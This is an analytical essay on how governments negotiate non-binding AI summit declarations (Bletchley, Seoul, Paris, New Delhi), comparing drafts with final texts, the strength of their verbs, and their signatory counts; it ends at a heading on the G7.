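# How multilateral AI declarations are negotiated and what their wording signals

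## What is a multilateral declaration, and how do governments agree on its text?

A multilateral declaration is a joint political text that several governments issue and that creates no legal obligation. Governments also call such texts communiqués, statements or calls. They have issued them for decades on subjects from human rights to forests, and since 2023 they have done so repeatedly on artificial intelligence, at summits in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, in the G7 group of rich democracies, at the United Nations and at conferences on military AI. Companies and civil society groups attend many of these meetings, but Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states still decide the agenda, the text and what happens to it afterwards.

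Multilateral declarations often read blandly, mostly because many government officials go over each sentence and any of them can object.

### What a signature commits a government to

Whether a text legally binds a state depends on what the states that adopted it intended. The most recent attempt to define non-binding texts comes from the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that reports to the UN General Assembly. In June 2026, the chair of its drafting committee presented a provisional definition in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026). It describes a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The committee also chose different terms for these texts, so states are "participants" that "adopt" them, rather than "parties" that "conclude" a treaty.

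A text's title does little to settle whether it is binding. The committee pointed to a dispute between Somalia and Kenya, in which the International Court of Justice did not treat the title "memorandum of understanding" as decisive. An explicit statement that the text is not binding counts for much more. The committee called such a statement "normally sufficient" to show intention, but not always, because other clauses might contradict it. For instance, a text could disclaim legal force and then set up a procedure for settling disputes.

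Members disagreed about whether a disclaimer should create a presumption that a text is non-binding, and some also warned against inferring that a text without one must be binding. That warning departs from older practice. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) reported that lawyers assumed a significant agreement between states was binding unless the states indicated otherwise.

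Drafters therefore choose their words carefully. In reply to a questionnaire from the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg human rights organisation, the EU listed expressions it treats as marks of a binding text, including "shall", "agree", "undertake", "decide" and "commit". Governments still often use "commit" in political declarations, which is safe only because the rest of the document makes clear that it isn't binding.

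As Abbott and colleagues explain, a state that signs a non-binding text exposes itself to appeals to the norm and political pressure, but not to the legal claims and remedies that other states can use under a treaty. A non-binding text can still help lawyers interpret a treaty, and over time it can contribute to customary law or a more binding agreement. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, was aspirational and not very precise, and a binding covenant later spelled out much of its content. A state that accepted the non-binding version may also find it harder to object to the binding one. Whether non-binding texts change conduct in the meantime is an empirical question, but governments' care over the wording suggests that they expect it to matter.

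### Why governments choose a weaker kind of promise

The legal scholar Guzman finds this choice puzzling. Because international law has few means of enforcement, one would expect states to make their promises as credible as they can, yet they often choose forms that make those promises less credible.

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that the weaker commitment in an informal agreement is useful to governments. A treaty makes a promise more credible because the state publicly stakes its reputation on it. Governments stake less on an informal agreement, but they can conclude it faster and with less publicity, avoid a ratification fight in parliament and withdraw more easily if circumstances change. Lipson notes that informal agreements can also settle major matters, including the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

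His notes on SALT II give an example. The United States never ratified this treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, but in 1981 the State Department announced that the United States "would not undercut" it as long as the Soviets did the same. The Reagan administration argued about the position for another year, and Reagan kept attacking the treaty in public. In 1985 he restated the promise but reserved the right to respond to Soviet violations. Each government got some restraint from the other, and the United States never had to say exactly which parts of the treaty it was observing.

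Similar reasons apply to AI. Ministers do not know what the technology will look like in two years, and a loose text is easier to revise than a treaty. Governments also disagree sharply about how much regulation they want, and more of them can accept a non-binding text because it intrudes less on national control. The drawback, which puzzles Guzman, is that other states learn less about what a government will do from a promise that is easy to make and easy to drop.

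### From first draft to last signature

The host, meaning the government that convenes the meeting, writes the first draft. This is a real advantage. Whatever the host puts in stays unless someone spends effort on removing it, and whatever it leaves out needs a sponsor. By the end the outcome can look like the host's alone. When the BRICS group of emerging economies met in New Delhi in September 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi proposed a 45-page declaration and all members approved it, according to Hindustan Times' *15 bilaterals, 3 days* (2026). (That document shares the name "New Delhi Declaration" with the text of the AI summit held in the same city seven months earlier. They are different texts.)

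Governments reply in writing. A foreign ministry collects objections from the other ministries with a stake in the draft and sends back deletions and insertions, which the host merges into a revised version. The General Secretariat of the Council of the EU, where the member governments meet, sent one such version from the AI summit to national delegations on 10 February 2026, nine days before the date in its preamble. The copy in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) still has the word "number" in brackets where the count of countries should go, and "A", "B" and "C" in place of the signatories. One sentence opens "In complimentarily with existing international and other initiatives". The faulty grammar probably means that several governments insisted on adding phrases to the sentence and nobody wanted to reopen it.

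Where governments cannot agree, the host puts the disputed words in square brackets. A hypothetical draft might read, "Participants [commit to] [will consider] sharing test results [, as appropriate]." Here one government wants "commit to", another wants "will consider", and a third will accept "commit to" if "as appropriate" is added. Words outside brackets are provisionally settled, so everyone can see how much is still in dispute. Delegations also use brackets to bargain. A delegation can bracket a passage it doesn't much mind, then drop its objection later in exchange for something it wants.

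Lower-level officials settle the easy disputes over bracketed text. The hard ones go to the leaders' personal representatives, called sherpas, who have the authority to trade a concession in one paragraph for a gain in another. When no trade works, negotiators usually fall back on agreed language, which is wording that the same governments accepted in an earlier text and cannot easily refuse.

The host may then start a silence procedure. It sends out a proposed final version with a deadline, and the text counts as agreed unless a government objects in time. NATO and the EU's foreign policy bodies also use this procedure. A government with doubts has to object by name and take the blame for the delay, rather than just withhold its approval, and many decide that the disputed phrase is not worth the trouble.

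Governments also need to clear the text at home. On 13 February the Council of the EU sent its delegations the New Delhi text again, unchanged, for the second step of the EU's approval procedure for non-binding instruments, so that the European Commission could endorse it for the Union at the summit. Any later change would presumably have raised doubts about whether that approval still held. Internal procedures like this partly fix a text before the summit begins.

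Declarations still sometimes change on the last day, so people may suspect a change when the text comes out late. Many people expected the New Delhi declaration on the Friday, but it came out late on the Saturday, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). A wait for signatures explains the delay at least as well as a dispute over wording. The closing paragraphs published by India's Ministry of External Affairs match the 10 February draft word for word, and Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* reported over 70 backers before the summit ended.

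Governments adopt a declaration in one of two ways. Bodies with fixed membership, such as BRICS, usually work by consensus, meaning the chair announces that the text is agreed and no member formally objects. At the AI summits, the host publishes a list of supporters, and a government that dislikes the text can stay off the list. About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and the list had 88 supporters. That figure includes organisations such as the EU, so at least thirty of the countries present were not on it.

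Lists of signatories also grow after the closing ceremony. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's public broadcaster News On AIR, gave the official count as 88 on 21 February. *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, from the civil society project CADE, lists 91. Comparisons of summits by number of signatories therefore depend on the date of each count.

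A government that joins a declaration despite misgivings can issue an explanation of position, which states how it interprets the text or which part it does not accept. Hungary did something similar in July 2026, when it attached a statement to the EU's approval of a non-binding roadmap with Latin American and Caribbean states, according to a Council of the EU agenda. Such statements are easy to miss because governments usually file them separately from the declaration.

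### Verbs and qualifiers

Much of the bargaining is over the verb that opens each sentence. Diplomats rank these verbs by how much a government commits to by using them. The second example below comes from the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, and the others come from the New Delhi draft.

| Verb | What a government does by using it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| commit to | promises its own future action | "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations" |
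| resolve to | announces a firm intention | "resolve to work together in an inclusive manner" |
| recognise | accepts that something is true or important | "recognize the importance of security in AI systems" |
| encourage | urges action, often by others | "encouraging international collaboration" |
| take note of | registers that something exists | "take note of the Global AI Impact Commons" |

No authority has fixed the full ranking of these verbs, and the order in the middle is arguable. "Encourage" could rank above "recognise" because it points toward an action, or below it because "recognise" involves the speaker's own assent. "Underscore" and "acknowledge" also fall somewhere in the middle.

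The weakest wording, "takes note of", has an official meaning. In *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"*, a decision adopted on 7 September 2001, the UN General Assembly described both terms as neutral, expressing "neither approval nor disapproval". The decision formally applies only to UN texts, but the same foreign ministries negotiate the AI summits and are unlikely to use the terms differently there. The Week listed a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, meant to widen access to basic AI resources, among the summit's key outcomes, but in the February draft governments only take note of it.

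How much a phrase commits a government to also depends on the verb's object. "Remain committed" is among the stronger verb phrases, but the New Delhi governments attached it to "advancing our shared aspirations", and it is hard to imagine conduct that would break that promise. A weaker verb with a specific object can commit a government to more.

Qualifiers also soften a text, in different ways. "Voluntary and non-binding", which the New Delhi drafters applied to that charter, removes any duty to take part. "Where appropriate", which they attached to open-source AI, keeps the duty but lets each government judge when it applies. "While respecting national laws" puts existing domestic law first. Other phrases make the promise depend on a country's situation. This device is older than AI, and Abbott and colleagues found it in binding treaties too, so a legally binding treaty can still leave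 a government almost free to do as it likes. The UN climate convention requires action only after states consider "their specific national and regional development priorities, objectives, and circumstances". Under the rules of the International Monetary Fund, members are to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies, "with due regard to" their circumstances.

### Measuring the strength of a text

Comparing declarations requires a measure of strength that does not depend on a single verb. Abbott and colleagues proposed three such measures, each of which varies by degree.

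Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the states that accept it. It ranges from unconditional duties in treaty language, through duties with escape clauses, exhortations and recommendations, to express denials of any intention to be bound. Precision is how clearly the text specifies the conduct it calls for. When precision is lowest, nobody could tell whether a state had complied. Delegation is the authority that states give a third party to interpret or apply the rules, or to make new ones. It ranges from courts with binding powers to a forum for talks.

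How binding an agreement is, how precise it is and how much authority it delegates can vary separately. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and human rights, was explicitly non-binding and delegated little, but it was fairly precise. The 1985 Vienna convention on the ozone layer was binding but vague. The G7 ranks lowest on all three, alongside "balance of power" and "spheres of influence".

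AI declarations hardly differ in legal obligation, because governments make them non-binding from the start. They vary more in precision, in delegation (whether governments give a task to a named panel, network or institute) and in the strength of their verbs.

The scheme deliberately excludes how demanding a text's content is. A non-binding declaration could have exactly the same substance as a treaty, and a text can be very precise about something trivial. Precision also does not guarantee constraint. In the paper's example, drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour may slow down more for a sign that reads "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55. But when no court can interpret a vague phrase, the governments it is meant to restrain will interpret it themselves, so vagueness usually works in their favour.

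### Strength against the number of signatories

A host wants a strong text and many signatories but can seldom get both. In a simplified example, the measures of strength are combined into one ten-point scale, which loses a good deal of detail, and five states will sign nothing stronger than 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 respectively. Raising the text's strength from 2 to 7 would reduce the possible signatories from five to two.

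If the host insists on unanimity, the text has strength 2, the most that the least willing state will accept, even though another state would have accepted 9.

Now suppose that the host is willing to lose signatories and wants the highest product of the text's strength and the number of signatories. It only needs to compare the five ceilings, because a text between two ceilings is weaker than one at the higher ceiling and loses the same states. For example, texts of strength 3 and 4 both lose one state. The third column of the table shows that the host should choose strength 4, which scores 16, although the most reluctant state won't sign.

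| Strength of text | Signatories, five states | Score | Signatories, six states | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 4 | 20 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 | 3 | 21 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 18 |

The result depends on the host's priorities and on treating all states alike. If the host mildly prefers firmer language, represented by raising strength to the power 1.25 before multiplying, the best text jumps from strength 4 to 7, with only two signatories. If the most reluctant state matters as much to the host as five ordinary ones, perhaps because the leading AI companies are based there, a text of strength 2 has the highest score, 18. A host dealing with a very powerful and very reluctant state therefore behaves much as it would if every state had to agree.

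The last two columns add a sixth state, which has no ceiling but refuses any text weaker than 5. Unanimity is now impossible, because no text can be both at most 2 and at least 5. Under a strict consensus rule, the meeting ends with no declaration. With an open list, the best text rises from strength 4 to 7. The host gains the demanding state but loses the two whose ceilings are 4 and 5, leaving three signatories out of six. The choice is close, since a text of strength 5 scores 20 and has four signatories.

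The sixth state also makes the list of signatories harder to interpret. At strength 4, one state does not sign because the text is too strong for it, and another because it is too weak. The texts of strength 4 and strength 5 each have four signatories, though not the same four, so the stronger text cannot be identified from the count alone.

So far the host has known every state's ceiling. In a real negotiation, it knows only what governments tell it, and they may understate their ceilings to get a softer text. Under unanimity this works, because any state can lower the text to 1 by claiming that it will accept nothing stronger. With an open list it can backfire. In the five-state example, if the state with a ceiling of 4 claims a ceiling of 2, a text at 5 now gives the host the best score, so the host publishes a text that the state cannot sign.

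## What changed between draft and final text at the AI summits?

A host learns what other governments will accept by showing them a text, so successive drafts are the best evidence of what it had to give up. That evidence is incomplete for the four AI summits. A news agency saw a Bletchley draft in October 2023 and quoted some of it. No draft of the Seoul texts of May 2024 appears to be public. Complete late drafts exist for Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), but both are almost identical to the final texts, so governments had already made their cuts. The few sentences quoted from the Bletchley draft are therefore better evidence of bargaining over wording than the two complete drafts.

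### Bletchley: "dangerous" goes, "catastrophic" stays

The British government sent its guests a draft communiqué dated 16 October 2023, about two weeks before the summit, and officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. Bloomberg's reporters saw the draft, and *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted several passages. The table shows the main changes alongside the final wording in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

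| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final declaration |
|---|---|---|
| How people ought to build AI | "must be designed" | "should be designed" |
| Misuse and loss of control | "The most significant of these risks arise" | "Substantial risks may arise" |
| What loss of control means | systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
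| Source of the worst harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Size of that harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Developers' most powerful systems | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
| Tests | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

The passage on control changed most in substance. The draft described a scenario in which an AI system pursues influence for itself at the expense of the people who are supposed to be in charge. To sign that, a government had to accept that a computer program might "seek" something, which many officials in 2023 thought was speculation. The final wording refers to alignment, the field's term for getting an AI system to do what people intend, and leaves open what a failure would look like. Officials who worry about power-seeking machines and those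 thinking only of badly specified software can both read their concern into it. The added word "unintended" also makes loss of control sound more like an engineering accident.

The drafters had also ranked the risks, with misuse and loss of control at the top. In the final text these risks are only "substantial", and they "may" arise. A government that thinks job losses or disinformation matter more can sign this wording more easily.

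Bloomberg's extracts from the draft contain the word "dangerous" four times, and the final declaration doesn't contain it. Its complete removal suggests that somebody objected to the word itself. One possible reason is that AI developers and testers already used "dangerous capabilities" as a semi-technical term for abilities such as helping someone build a weapon, and the term implied that somebody should restrict them. The replacement, "significant", is much vaguer because it could describe any impressive ability.

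The word "catastrophic" stayed in the final text. Judging by Bloomberg's report, it was the word Sunak pushed for hardest. A host with limited goodwill would sensibly use it to keep that word and concede on the rest, but no published account confirms that Sunak made such a trade.

Not all the edits weakened the text. "Significant" harm became "serious" harm, which is at least as strong, although the drafters may only have wanted to avoid repeating "significant", which had replaced "dangerous" in the same sentence. The final passage on developers' responsibility also mentions safety testing and evaluations. Bloomberg's quotation from the draft does not, but the quotation may be incomplete.

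It is unknown who asked for these changes, and Milligan and Deutsch do not attribute an objection to any government. They report only the European Commission's negotiating position. The Commission wanted a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety and a text that fit the EU's own AI legislation, including a focus on cyberattacks and on advanced systems escaping control. It therefore probably did not ask for the softer passage on control. The changes could have come from any of 28 countries, including the United States and China.

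The phrase "existing international fora" appears four times in the final declaration, once in each sentence in which governments "resolve" to do something. They resolve to work together through these fora, to intensify cooperation through them, to support a research network including through them, and to sustain a dialogue that engages them. This also looks like the result of bargaining, although the passages Bloomberg quoted don't show whether the phrase was already in the draft. The repetition suggests that at least one delegation wanted a guarantee, wherever the text promised new cooperation, that Britain was not building a rival to the UN or the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies that has its own AI principles. In return, the British got a mention of "future international AI Safety Summits" as a channel for cooperation in one of the four sentences.

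Some British proposals never reached the text. A document accompanying the draft proposed a panel of experts, nominated by participating countries, to write an annual report on the state of AI safety science. The UK also wanted follow-up meetings every six months. The final declaration mentions neither a panel nor an interval. Governments resolved to support a research network and looked forward to meeting again in 2024. Yet both ideas more or less went ahead. According to GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, the process behind the International AI Safety Report began at Bletchley, and an interim version came out at Seoul a little over six months later. A host can pursue a proposal outside the declaration, so its absence from the text is weak evidence that it failed.

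### Seoul: separate texts for separate groups

South Korea's summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 produced several texts, which partly avoided the choice between strong language and many signatories that a host faces with a single text. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists three government documents: a leaders' declaration, its annex and a ministerial statement. Ten countries and the EU signed the declaration on 21 May, and twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement the next day.

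The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten had been at Bletchley, and the other nine are allies or close partners of the United States. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that this group agreed to launch an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Such an agreement is much easier in a small group whose members mostly trust one another with technical information.

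AI companies, but no governments, signed a separate text promising to identify and prevent serious risks from their models and to be transparent about how they did so. This distinction matters most for China. According to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*, China attended the Seoul summit but did not join the governments' pledges, while two Chinese companies signed the company text.

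Of the two government texts, the one with more signatories contains the most precise promise. Ministers undertook to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe, and they aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit. Nothing in the Bletchley Declaration is as specific. Texts with more signatories usually make weaker commitments, but China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign this one. The absence of one reluctant state may have allowed the others to agree on firmer wording.

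Seoul's ministerial figure of 27 countries is the one comparable to Bletchley's 28. The figure of ten comes from the separate leaders' meeting, to which few countries were invited, so it does not show a collapse in support.

### Paris: the cuts came before the leak

The French host's ambitions shrank early, judging by reporting from Frank Hersey of MLex, a regulatory news service, who saw several drafts. In mid-December 2024, two months before the summit, the draft closing statement aimed at an international consensus on a system of AI governance (Hersey, 2024, *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit*). It also provided for a new global forum, with contributions from the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the network of safety institutes.

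In an early draft of the Paris statement, participants committed to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. In the final statement, they wrote, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". The verb changed from one of the strongest in diplomatic usage to one of the weakest, and the sentence lost its only provision for follow-up. Hersey (2025) reports in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* that the work of the safety institutes' network also disappeared from the text.

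*Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 4 February, six days before the summit, that the agreement's ambitions had shrunk again on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. The UN had become more prominent and the OECD less so.

In the week before the summit, the AI policy newsletter Transformer published *Leaked*, which contains a complete draft dated 30 January 2025. That draft already includes the phrase "we note the voluntary commitments". It proposes no new global forum, does not mention safety institutes, and relies on the Global Dialogue and scientific panel that governments had already agreed to set up at the UN. Those passages must therefore have been weakened between mid-December and the end of January.

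Many governments had access to the text in that period. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission showed drafts to member state officials on 14, 21 and 31 January and invited written comments. The register in the Austrian Parliament's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Austria's comments, dated 31 January. The Council's note attributes the revisions in the last EU version to this feedback. But that version is nearly the same as the leaked one, so the final round of comments can't have changed much.

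The cuts may simply have reflected France's own priorities, since the summit's organisers had little interest in catastrophic risk. The change of US administration on 20 January does not explain them well. The 30 January draft still had references to inclusivity, diversity, gender equality and sustainability, language that Transformer predicted the Trump administration would find hard to sign. Dropping the monitoring of safety commitments did not address that problem.

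Very little changed after 30 January. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) replaces "XX countries" in the leaked copy with "over 100 countries" and names, in a footnote, the nine founding members of a platform for public-interest AI. It also adds a footnote on the UN's information society summit, a capital letter and a comma. The draft's mistakes remain, apparently because nobody wanted to reopen the text even to correct them. Governments still "take notes of" discussions elsewhere and want to learn about the job market "though the creation of network of Observatories".

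The leaked draft and the final statement share a sentence about taking notes of discussions in international fora. The version in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, instead has the sentence, "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." France and India, which co-chaired the summit, had run a working group that tried to produce such a map. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by co-chairs Singh and Verdier, describes seven months of meetings with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The group never published its review, and the final statement omits the sentence about the mapping. Either someone added that sentence after 30 January and someone else had it removed, or two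 versions were circulating at once.

The episode also shows that a text can still change after the EU approves it. According to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), all member states had approved the statement by the evening of 6 February, after two extensions of a procedure opened only the day before. The version of 7 February changed only the title, so the text they approved presumably included the sentence about mapping. Four days later, the Commission signed the statement without that sentence. Italy voted in favour but attached a statement that it would decide later whether to join the public-interest platform, because "there are not enough details about it available to date".

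France's influence as host is visible in the first paragraph of the final statement, which calls AI's rapid development "a major paradigm shift". In a November 2024 note to EU ministers (Council of the EU, *AI Action Summit*, 2024), France had written that the rapid progress of AI "represents a paradigm shift".

### Who signed in Paris

Published counts of the signatories differ. On the day, MLex (2025) counted 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union, out of about 100 countries taking part. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* gives 61 countries and regional blocs. The first published list has 58 country entries, but Estonia appears twice, so the correct number is 57. The list also includes the UN, the OECD, the Council of Europe and non-governmental signatories such as a consumer organisation, the Paris university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face, for a total of 73 entries.

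The United Kingdom and the United States are the best-known absences from the list of signatories. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are also missing, though all four supported the 2023 Bletchley declaration. No one treated their absence as a refusal, and some of them may not have cleared the text in time or sent anyone with the authority to sign.

France kept its text, and the United States, home to the most advanced AI companies, did not sign. France had some warning, since Transformer's article appeared before the summit. But the EU's governments had formally approved the wording by 6 February, and reopening it for Washington would have meant asking 27 capitals again over a weekend, with no guarantee that the Americans would sign. CSIS points out that France had also made agreement harder by inviting more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had invited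 about 100 people from some 30 countries.

### New Delhi: the draft was already final

The EU's papers are also the main source on the New Delhi summit. The European Commission announced on 15 January 2026 that it intended to enter discussions on a declaration, according to the Austrian Parliament's register entry, *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). The Council of the EU circulated a text on 10 February, which left less than four weeks for the EU to take any part in the bargaining. The Council labelled the text "revised" in its cover note, so at least one earlier version exists, but none is public.

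Apart from blanks for the countries, that text differs from the declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) only in minor copyedits. The garbled sentence in the preamble became grammatical, "centered" became "centred", and one comma was added. Nothing substantive changed in the last eleven days, which included the summit itself.

The most detailed account of the negotiations is *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) by DGA Group, a consultancy that advises companies on government affairs. It reports that a planned "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the talks. It also notes that the final text omits "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Modi's speech, and attributes the softer wording to external pressure. The EU reportedly endorsed the declaration but withheld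 support from certain deliverables that it thought duplicated UN work.

DGA Group names no source and does not identify who applied the pressure. The words "inclusivity", "inclusive", "safe" and "safety" are absent from the New Delhi text, which fits a deliberate renaming of the Commons, but only an earlier draft could prove that anyone deleted them. There is decent circumstantial evidence of American pressure, though it remains an inference. The Paris statement used "inclusive" four times and the United States stayed away, while the New Delhi text doesn't use the word and the United States joined. The wording gives some support to the reported EU reservation, because the governments merely "take note of" most of the deliverables.

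The New Delhi passage on security has the same structure as a sentence from Bletchley, probably because diplomats reused agreed language. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later text replaces "risks" with "security aspects", omits the reference to action, and calls the work "important" rather than "especially urgent". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the same movement across the summits, from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi.

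Once the wording was settled, India focused on getting more signatories. The government said it published the declaration a day late to maximise their number, according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today. The report counted 86 countries at release, which is probably consistent with the official count of 88, which included organisations. DGA Group counted 89. The ministry's list has since grown to 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries.

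Fifty of the 57 countries on the Paris list are also on this one. The other seven are Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. Forty countries are new, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and Iran. The list includes both Israel and Iran, and both Russia and Ukraine, which suggests that the text requires little of the countries on it.

### Were the two later texts empty?

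Critics said the leaked Paris draft lacked substance. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that it "says effectively nothing except for platitudes", with nothing concrete on technical research or government testing of AI systems. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it a wasted opportunity. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, described it as a "vague, fluffy document bereft of firm commitments and concrete actions".

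The host's choice explains the weak safety wording of the Paris text better than the size of the group does. Jessica Galissaire, one of the experts Euronews (2025) consulted, gave the more common explanation that seeking the smallest common denominator in a large group often produces a very weak statement. But a true lowest common denominator would have been acceptable to Washington, and the French text was not. The countries most likely to have wanted weak safety wording did not sign.

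The French organisers did not really deny dropping the old agenda. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, called catastrophic risks "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. Her introduction to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* presents the event as a turn to reality and action. Transformer replied that there was already experimental evidence of misaligned and deceptive behaviour in AI systems. A friendlier commentary at eTrade for all argues that France deliberately lowered its ambitions to concentrate on immediate benefits, even calling the text a "statement" rather than a "declaration".

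This is a coherent defence of the agenda, whatever one thinks of Bouverot's claim about the evidence, but a weaker account of the drafting. The December draft included a global forum and an early draft included a monitoring clause, so the drafters once had those ambitions and gave them up. The statement also leaves out several of the host's stated concerns. Stieffatre reported that Macron called at the summit for a "framework of trust" to protect privacy and creativity and to prevent the use of AI for mass control, but the statement does not mention privacy, creativity or mass control.

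It is partly unfair to call the Paris summit empty on subjects other than safety. Nine named countries launched a public-interest platform, and governments welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy organisation, called the observatory an "important step forward" and the platform "promising", though he also wanted stronger efforts against systemic risks. Italy's complaint about missing details was a reasonable description of the platform's progress.

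New Delhi drew similar criticism. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" and said the American signature showed that its agenda was one the AI industry approved of. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) noted that the declaration sets out principles without mechanisms to hold anyone to them. Brookings (2026) read the American signature more mildly, as a hint that Washington might support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures.

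Kak's inference is uncertain because China, Russia and the whole EU also signed, and they do not share the American view of regulation. Everyone may have signed because the text contains too little to object to, which is at least as likely as the text favouring one side's agenda. The New Delhi governments "take note of" something six times. The few things they say they will do themselves include working "to foster shared understanding" and remaining committed to shared aspirations.

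The Indian side measured success differently. News On AIR, the public broadcaster, described the list as a "broad-based global consensus" on using AI for growth and social good. A guest on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, who had attended all four summits, made a more substantial argument. He said people in New Delhi discussed crop yields, public services and jobs, which he saw not as diluting the safety agenda but as necessary for building an agenda that reaches beyond the few countries with leading AI companies. That is a good argument for widening the subject, but doing so would not have required leaving out catastrophic harm. The Bletchley Declaration had covered it alongside health, education, food security and the development gap.

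Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential". He said the most important thing was to have commitments at all, and that governments should build binding ones on top of them.

### Counting the words

Some of the critics' impressions can be checked by counting. The counts below cover the body of each text, without titles, headings, paragraph numbers, footnotes or lists of signatories. "Safe" and "safety" are counted together, including in names such as "AI Safety Summit". "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", and "as appropriate" means that exact phrase. The table gives only the signatories for Seoul, because that summit spread its content over several documents with different signatories and no single one is a counterpart to the other summits' texts.

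| Text | Words | Signatories | Safe/safety | Risk | Voluntary | As appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | about 1,135 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | 15 | 18 | 0 | 3 |
| Seoul, 2024 | – | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | – | – | – | – |
| Paris, 2025 | about 790 | 57 countries on the first list, plus organisations | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
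| New Delhi, 2026 | about 890 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A column in Deccan Herald gave the length of the Paris statement as 799 words, which matches the count used here if the six paragraph numbers are included. The columnist added that one "had to squint" to find anything about safety, which is about right. Of the statement's six mentions of safety, two are in strings of adjectives ("ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"), one is in the name of the Bletchley summit, and none refers to a specific hazard. The only "risks" it mentions are to the integrity of information.

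The Bletchley Declaration never uses "voluntary", but it uses "as appropriate" three times, "where appropriate" twice and "based on national circumstances" twice. These phrases soften what governments said they would do. The New Delhi drafters used "voluntary" ten times, attaching it to nearly every charter, platform and playbook, even though governments had not promised to use them. Because the word changes nothing in law, its repetition suggests that some signatories were anxious about even appearing to accept an obligation.

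Word counts like these can mislead, because a single strong sentence may outweigh fifteen mentions of a word, and a government may take safety seriously but call it "security", a word the New Delhi text uses twice. The counts are more persuasive when several related words disappear together. "Human rights" appears three times each in the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris statement but never in the New Delhi declaration. "Governance" appears five times in the Paris text and is also absent from New Delhi's. On the Friday of the New Delhi summit, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The declaration was published the next day, with the United States among its endorsers.

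## Do smaller groups agree on stronger text?

India got 90 countries onto the New Delhi declaration by asking almost nothing of them. Three smaller groups have produced firmer wording. The G7 has sought firmer text since 2023, and two more groups did so in the autumn of 2026. Some two dozen governments backed an appeal by Finland and Norway, and a smaller number joined AI companies in a declaration that President Macron hosted in Paris. But the largest of the three groups made the firmest demand, so size seems to matter less than whether the signatories include the people who would have to act on the text.

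### The G7's code of conduct

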